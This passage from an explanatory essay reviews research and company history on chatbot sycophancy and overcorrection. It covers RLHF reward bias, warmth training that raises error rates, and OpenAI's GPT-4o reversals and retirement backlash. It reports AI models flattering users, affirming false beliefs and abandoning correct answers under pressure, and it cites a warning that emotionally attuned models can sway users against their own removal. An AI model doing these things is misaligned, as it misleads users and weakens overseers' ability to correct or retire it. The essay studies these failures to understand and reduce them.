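Lee derives a rule for when such a challenge helps. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons:

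change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when *a* is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 76%, and the model's initial accuracy was 66%. If it had started at 80% with the same values of *c* and *k*, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy by about 2.2 points. The same tendency to change answers when challenged can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, so no single level of it is right for every subject.

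Lee also looked for an internal signal common to both kinds of change, correcting a mistake and caving. A signal that predicted when a model would correct itself also helped predict when it would cave, but only when replies were short. Part of the trade-off in other laboratory studies may therefore come from cutting models off before they finish reasoning.

The challenge in this study contained no information, so the results concern how models correct themselves, not whether they accept evidence. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. If the results hold more widely, a chatbot's fast mode would have a worse trade-off than its reasoning mode.

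### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward signal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with mistaken users. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of a response *y* is proportional to

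old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

where *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose that every response agreeing with a mistaken user earns *d* more than every response correcting the user. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e^(βd). A model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. If *βd* is 1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. If correction earns more, so that *βd* is −1, it agrees only 8% of the time.

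A slight preference for agreement among the people who rate responses can therefore become a strong one in the model. To measure how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took prompts in which the user was mistaken, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts, with larger increases when there were more responses to pick from, and reduced it on the others.

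The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because a user with a misconception will tend to like an answer that shares it. They did not test this, but users were rating responses to their own prompts when they gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI turned into a reward signal before the failure of April 2025.

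As a remedy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty:

corrected reward = r − λ·A·F

Here *A* is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, *F* is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. *F* is difficult to determine, and a company that can detect agreement but not error would have to penalize agreement with all users, right or wrong, which amounts to lowering the threshold. The researchers proved that their penalty changes the result of training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

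In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues challenged the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They studied three small models whose makers had released a copy from each stage of training, and tested whether each copy abandons right answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and validates people who ask for personal advice.

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Sycophancy scores after the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came in one model's final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and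 it included the four datasets that most strongly activated each model's internal direction for sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in this argument. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have inherited a habit that human ratings first created. The researchers also found that the preferred responses leaned more toward sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three model families.

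The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. If rewards favor agreement on a minority of prompts and correction on the rest, preference training should raise sycophancy on some tests and lower it on others, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues found. The origin of sycophancy matters to a company trying to fix it because changing the reward removes only the sycophancy that the reward added. If the rest comes from earlier training, the company has to train the model against it, and doing so strongly enough may also make the model agree less with users who are right.

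### Warmth and reliability

OpenAI says it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 without making it more sycophantic. Research on other models suggests this is hard to do. In the *Nature* study *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses. The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and that the warm models more often affirmed false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

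In the experiment described in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers rewrote each chatbot response in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

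| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

These are averages over all the models and tests, so the 10 to 30 points in the abstract probably describe the conditions that warmth affected most. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion, an increase of 11.9 points even when the user stated no false belief.

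As a control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained two of the models on those. Error rates in these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the problem. The warm models also kept their general ability, doing about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one test. They wrote shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the effect.

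The models' greater willingness to agree with users explains only part of these results. Errors also rose when the user had expressed no opinion, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The training seems to have made the models less accurate as well as more agreeable, although the preprint does not establish why.

OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 could still be true, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, whereas a company can reward accuracy and penalize sycophancy at the same time. When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to make two models warmer, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The study also doesn't show that chatbots should be cold, because whenever users in these tests stated a belief, it was wrong.

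Anthropic has described a similar tension in its Claude models. In December 2025 it wrote that it had trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back on users, that this sometimes felt excessive in testing, and that it had reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku was better than Opus at changing course in conversations that had already gone wrong, which Anthropic attributed to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with warm and cold training because it is a company's interpretation of differences between whole models, but it concerns products that people used.

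### Balanced training

Training a model on users who are right as well as users who are wrong can avoid the trade-off, as it did in the trivia experiment by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal.

Ma and colleagues got less consistent results when they trained models on pressure and evidence together. In one of the best results, on questions about obscure people and things, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 46.9 points less often and used reference notes 13.5 points more often. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the model did not improve at both resisting pressure and using evidence. On math problems, the same Llama model yielded 11.1 points more often. Qwen3-8B did worst, improving at both on only one of the four question sets, perhaps because it seldom yielded to begin with and the training had little to fix.

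Balanced examples include cases where a model should hold firm and cases where it should give way, but training on them doesn't guarantee that the model learns to tell these cases apart.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Beigi and colleagues tried to teach that distinction directly with SMART, a method that rewards a model for how it reasons as well as for its final answer. It has two stages:

1. The model explores many lines of reasoning about a question, trying more alternatives at points where it is unsure. Each step earns a reward for how much it reduces the uncertainty about the correct answer.
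2. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps and answers that earned high rewards more likely.

The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, rewarded only the final answer in this comparison. Without any suggestion from the user, the model correctly answered 48.9% of the questions in the right-hand column.

| Method | Right suggestions accepted | Correct answers despite a wrong suggestion |
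|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree | 35.2% | 20.1% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 75.2% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 48.4% |

Fine-tuning and step-by-step thinking seem to differ in how readily they make the model accept suggestions, not in how well they help it tell right ones from wrong ones. The model that thought step by step accepted most suggestions, right or wrong, and the fine-tuned one resisted more of both. SMART did nearly as well as the better of the two on right suggestions and far better than either on wrong ones, as we would expect if it improved the model's ability to tell them apart. With SMART, the other two models in the study accepted 64.8% and 79.6% of right suggestions, more than with any other method.

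The improvement carried over only partly to new situations. When the researchers trained LLaMA2 on one form of sycophancy and tested it on another, its accuracy was 31.6% to 35.2%, well below its results on the form it had trained on. Training on one collection of questions and testing on another gave an accuracy of 24.5% or 37.8%, depending on which collection was used for training. SMART also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so only the model's maker or someone with its weights can use it. The study used models of about 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much SMART would improve a current chatbot that already reasons at length.

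### Asking for the opposite case

Users can try to reduce sycophancy with a prompt, but the obvious prompt is unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a hint like "It is certainly the case" or its negation. Their score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a hint toward yes ÷ share of "yes" after a hint toward no)

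A score of 0 means the hints cancel out, 1 means the model says yes ten times as often when the user leans toward yes, and a negative score means it tends to contradict the user. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64, so the hint made it about four times as likely to say yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model with a negative average on these questions, at −0.06, which fits Anthropic's remark about the model's pushback.

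A plain instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Haiku further toward contradicting users. The instruction helped least when users sounded certain, which is when most models were easiest to sway.

Bhalla and Gligorić instead prompt the model to consider the opposite case, using ten worked examples. In each, the model identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the reverse, reasons from general knowledge, gives the answer it would choose if it ignored the user, and then decides. With this prompt, Llama 4 Scout's score dropped to 0.07 when the user sounded fairly sure and 0.06 when the user sounded certain. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37 when the user sounded certain.

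Haiku overcorrected, scoring −0.08, −0.24 and −0.37 as the user's certainty increased. At −0.37, it said yes less than half as often when the user was sure the answer was yes as when the user was sure it was no. Most of this effect was present without the prompt, when Haiku scored −0.35 with users who were sure. But applying the same prompt to every model moved Haiku, which was not sycophantic to begin with, further in the wrong direction.

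The questions in this test have no agreed answers, so the scores don't measure whether a model became more accurate. A model could also score near zero by ignoring everything users tell it. The researchers checked for this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to the evidence. They did not run that check on Haiku, where the risk of overcorrection was greater.

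### Separating the directions

Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. In principle, one vector could make the model yield less to pressure and another could make it use evidence more. The two vectors overlap, so Ma and colleagues removed the shared part from each.

The researchers counted a setting as a success if yielding did not rise and the model made better use of evidence from both a reference note and the user. Separating the directions raised successes from 5 to 10 out of 36 settings. Gemma-3-4B went from three successes to five, but Llama-3.1-8B went from two to one. Gemma's best result, which cut yielding by 10.3 points and raised the use of evidence by 6.2 and 9.9, came without separating the directions. All of these results come from a single set of multiple-choice questions.

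Lee found no steering that reduced caving alone. In Qwen3-4B, a strong enough push cut the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. Removing the component shared with self-correction did not help. (To save computing time, Lee tested this with models that answered without reasoning first, the condition in which the two behaviors are most closely linked.)

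Lee then tried steering Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answer only when another signal predicted that the answer was right. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while the same steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have improved it by 6.9. The signal scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 81% of the time, which corresponds to two curves in the opening illustration with centers only about 1.2 apart.

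## Why do companies overshoot and reverse, and what would damp the swing?

A company that has made its chatbot too cold or too stubborn can notice and correct this. Whether the chatbot's behavior then settles or keeps swinging depends partly on how soon the company sees the effect of each change and how strongly it reacts. The company changes the chatbot in response to complaints and usage data, and finds out later what the change did. This is a feedback loop, and a feedback loop that reacts strongly to old information tends to overshoot.

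### A toy model

Let *x* be how far a chatbot's warmth is from the company's target, with positive numbers for too warm and negative numbers for too cold. It starts at 10. Each release removes a share *k* of the deviation that the company observes. If the company observes the current version,

next x = current x − k · current x

If its information is one release old, it responds to the previous version instead:

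next x = current x − k · previous x

The previous version's deviation is also 10 at the start. All the numbers are invented.

| Releases so far | Removes 80%, current information | Removes 80%, one release late | Removes 25%, one release late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

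If information arrives late and each release corrects 80% of the reported deviation, the first release cuts the deviation from 10 to 2. The company is still reading complaints about the 10, so it removes another 8 and reaches −6. In the next release it responds to the 2, which makes a chatbot that is already too cold slightly colder.

With this delay, 25% is the largest correction that never overshoots. Larger ones swing past the target and gradually settle, except at 100%, where the swing never dies out. But a company that corrects by 25% still has three quarters of the original failure after one release, which is hard to defend if the failure is hurting people.

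A company could also avoid the overshoot by allowing for corrections whose effects it has not yet seen. At the second release, it would subtract the 8 it had already removed from the 10 in its reports and correct only the remaining 2. This requires predicting how strongly a change will act. OpenAI could not do that in April 2025, when changes that had looked good separately together made GPT-4o flatter people.

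The model assumes a single trait, a fixed target and perfect measurements, but a real company may change its target and hears mostly from unhappy people. The model also can't represent a chatbot getting better at telling cases apart.

The delay also varies. OpenAI reacted to the flattery of April 2025 within days, and to complaints of coldness that August in about a week. Changes that require training a new model take longer. GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1, but OpenAI's executives said they had been working on it for "many months", according to Axios. So the company must have settled much of GPT-5.2's design before the public had used GPT-5.1.

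### Growth and satisfaction

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track ChatGPT's use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because OpenAI had until then focused on whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure for updates to GPT-4o, and the flattering version did well on it.

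An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. That is surely true of many people. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 others for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. But a company that judges its chatbot by how many users return will count these heavy users as successes whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

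The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not return to the idea until months later, after it had learned how severe the effects were on some users. The company already had evidence, but disagreement about it caused the delay.

An average can also hide rare harm. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. In a hypothetical A/B test with 100,000 users, about 70 would show such signs, too few to move the average rating.

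Satisfaction ratings have their own bias. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline with no such instructions. In a test where a user kept pressing for a different answer, the accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

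About 400 people then each used one of the four personas, either to discuss policies such as a four-day workweek or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly.

The two sycophantic personas got no better ratings than the baseline, but each study had about 50 people per persona and could have missed a small preference. If ChatGPT users respond the same way, a company that follows its satisfaction scores will tend to reverse a correction against sycophancy but have little reason to add flattery beyond the usual level. People may have disliked the accurate persona's tone rather than its disagreement, since its instructions could have changed both.

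### Competition

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. He wrote to all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

That same month, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. So OpenAI was worried about the appeal of a model that outsiders considered safer than its predecessor. It released the warmer GPT-5.1 in November. The order of events fits a commercial motive, but nothing in the reporting links the growth goal to the change in tone.

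On December 1, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed projects such as advertising. Associated Press (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, listed speed, reliability and personalization as areas to improve, and noted that Google had released Gemini 3 the month before.

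In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann summarizes more of the memo's contents, which the Journal published later. Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer. Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. That goes further than the memo, because user signals can also reveal slow or wrong answers. Still, OpenAI knew the risk of sycophancy, because the April update had also aimed to make better use of feedback.

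OpenAI's executives played the episode down. According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap described a code red as something many businesses declare occasionally to sharpen their focus. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, denied that the company had rushed GPT-5.2 and told reporters that it was safer than earlier models on emotional reliance, among other things.

A leaderboard based on votes rewards agreement, but only mildly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how far answers validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), people preferred the more validating answer 28.4% of the time and the less validating one 19.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally validating.

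The 8.6-point gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, where agreement does the most damage. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less validating answer. What a company learns about its users' preferences therefore depends a good deal on whom it asks and how.

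### Urgency after bad press

Bad publicity gives a company less time to decide. On the Monday after the flattering update, OpenAI's teams gathered in an improvised war room, and Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

Haste explains only some cases of overcorrection. OpenAI's hurried response in April was a rollback, which did not overshoot. The cooler manner of GPT-5 came more than three months later. Haste did more harm where the only quick remedy was a blunt one, as with the limits on Bing and Replika. Reversals can also be hasty. Altman promised paying users the return of GPT-4o the day after OpenAI removed it, which left little time to find out how many people wanted it back.

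### Grief and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

People attached to a chatbot can experience a change in its personality as a loss. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% when Replika removed erotic roleplay, and from 20% to 33% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

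De Freitas warns that these are words in posts, not diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. For ChatGPT, the comparison also cannot separate the effects of the colder personality from those of the other changes OpenAI made that week.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows in more detail what people objected to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and some expressed both. Most of the posts fit none of the study's categories.

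Many users also resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that forced removal turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. The data show only that the two kinds of language appeared together, and the posts came from 381 accounts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had found a similar mixture in Japanese and English comments. It quotes one person who had cried all morning and another who thought the new model reasoned badly, and both asked for the old model as an option.

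*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, using 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by theme, reason and demand. People wanted to keep the model because of their relationship with it, but they also argued that the replacement was inadequate or that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's supporters some grounds for complaint. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch people who had chosen GPT-4o to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." On February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the API name for ChatGPT's latest version of GPT-4o without offering a fixed copy, so developers could not preserve that version.

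These posts are a poor guide to what the average user wanted, and some of the complaints may be a product of the behavior that the company is trying to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its removal.

### Why one default cannot please everyone

Even without attachment, users want opposite things. Take again the 100 imaginary users whose ideals run evenly from 0 to 100 and who tolerate a miss of up to 30 points. At any warmth from 40 to 60, 40 of them complain. A company that listens to whichever group is louder will therefore always have a reason to change the warmth again.

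Two presets, at 25 and 75, would satisfy all 100 if everyone picked the nearer one. But if 80 of them never open the settings and stay on a default of 50, about 32 of those 80 will still complain. (The even spread is the least favorable part of this example. If most people's wishes were close to 50, a single default would do much better.)

### Undoing a change before redesigning it

A rollback is the safest quick response because it restores a version whose behavior the company already knows, so it cannot overshoot into an unfamiliar failure. OpenAI's rollbacks of GPT-4o and o4-mini both removed the new problem, and nobody reported an opposite one afterward.

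A rollback restores the earlier version's flaws too. OpenAI returned to a GPT-4o that also flattered people, and that model remained the default until August. OpenAI would have done better to treat the rollback as a temporary fix, then reduce the remaining flattery in small steps and measure the effect of each one. The 25% column of the toy model describes that approach.

### Testing before release

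Testing before launch shortens the delay, because the company sees a change's effects before its users do. OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even if they showed up only in "proxy measurements or qualitative signals".

The public record does not show how strictly OpenAI uses test results to block launches. It released GPT-5.1 Instant even though some of its own safety tests showed a decline, which may have been reasonable if the decline was small. But a test can block a launch only if the company decides beforehand how large a decline is too large. Outsiders seldom hear about launches that a test stopped, so they can't count those as easily as the cases where testing failed.

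OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers know they are trying something new and can explain what bothers them instead of only clicking thumbs-down. But they are probably more enthusiastic than most users. If the company asks only whether they like the new version, they may approve of flattery just as the users in the A/B tests did.

Tests have to count both unwarranted agreement and unwarranted disagreement. SycoDrift, a promising test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, uses 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. A grader judges whether each claim deserves agreement and rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

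Its main score, however, is the rate of inappropriate agreement. A reply that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as "inappropriate pushback", which does not affect that score. The prepared claims are also all invalid, contested or unverifiable, so the test has few chances to catch a model objecting to something plainly true. A company that trained against this score alone could overcorrect without noticing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues already have the categories needed to score inappropriate pushback, and reporting both scores side by side would fix most of the problem.

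A specification can help by naming both failures, so that trainers and testers know what to aim for. The October 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec does this for users with delusions. OpenAI says the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas, which rules out both coldness and agreement. But naming a failure does little unless developers also test for it, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

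### Retiring models gradually

Retiring the old model gradually reduces the pressure for a sudden reversal. It also gives the company better information, because people who can use both models can compare them, and their complaints about the new one are less mixed up with frustration at losing the old one.

OpenAI has given more notice over time. It removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025 and with about two weeks' notice in February 2026. In May 2026 it announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for its reasoning model o3. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* describes a gentler process for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for particular tasks. Custom GPTs keep working until the retirement date, and OpenAI plans to help people move them to a replacement.

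Advance notice has not prevented protest. Users objected in February 2026, and again in November when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, as Blake reported. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how a relationship with a chatbot should end. They expect more such endings as regulators require protections for vulnerable users. Keeping an old model available also prolongs its faults. By keeping GPT-4o available to users who were attached to it, OpenAI also extended their use of a more sycophantic model.

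### Personality settings and the risk of flattery

Settings directly address conflicting user preferences. By January 2026, people could choose a base style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emojis separately. A person who finds the default too cold can change it without making it too warm for someone else.

The obvious objection is that people who choose warmth may also get flattery, as the warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests, or may want flattery. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) assigned personas to language models and found that agreeable personas made many of the models more sycophantic.

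Personalization can have the same effect without anyone choosing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different person, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect may differ in size in ChatGPT, but personalization was one of the improvements Altman called for in his code red.

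One reply is that a setting can change how a chatbot talks without changing when it disagrees. The experiments do not rule this out. Ibrahim and colleagues made their training examples warmer using instructions to reassure users and validate their feelings, as well as to write in a relaxed, conversational style. A setting that changed only the style might do less harm. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found no link, or a reversed one, between agreeableness and sycophancy in some models, and it recommends adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas.

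Demand for flattery may also be weaker than the objection assumes, since the people in Naveed and Fain's studies did not prefer the sycophantic personas to the ordinary one. Withholding the settings would not stop people who want flattery from getting it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who respond to disruptive updates by writing their own instructions for a companion or moving it to another company's platform.

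The reply is convincing for a small number of presets, because a company can run the same tests on each and withdraw any that makes the chatbot accept more false claims than it does by default. It is weaker for instructions that users write themselves and for memories of past conversations, because there are too many combinations to test in advance.
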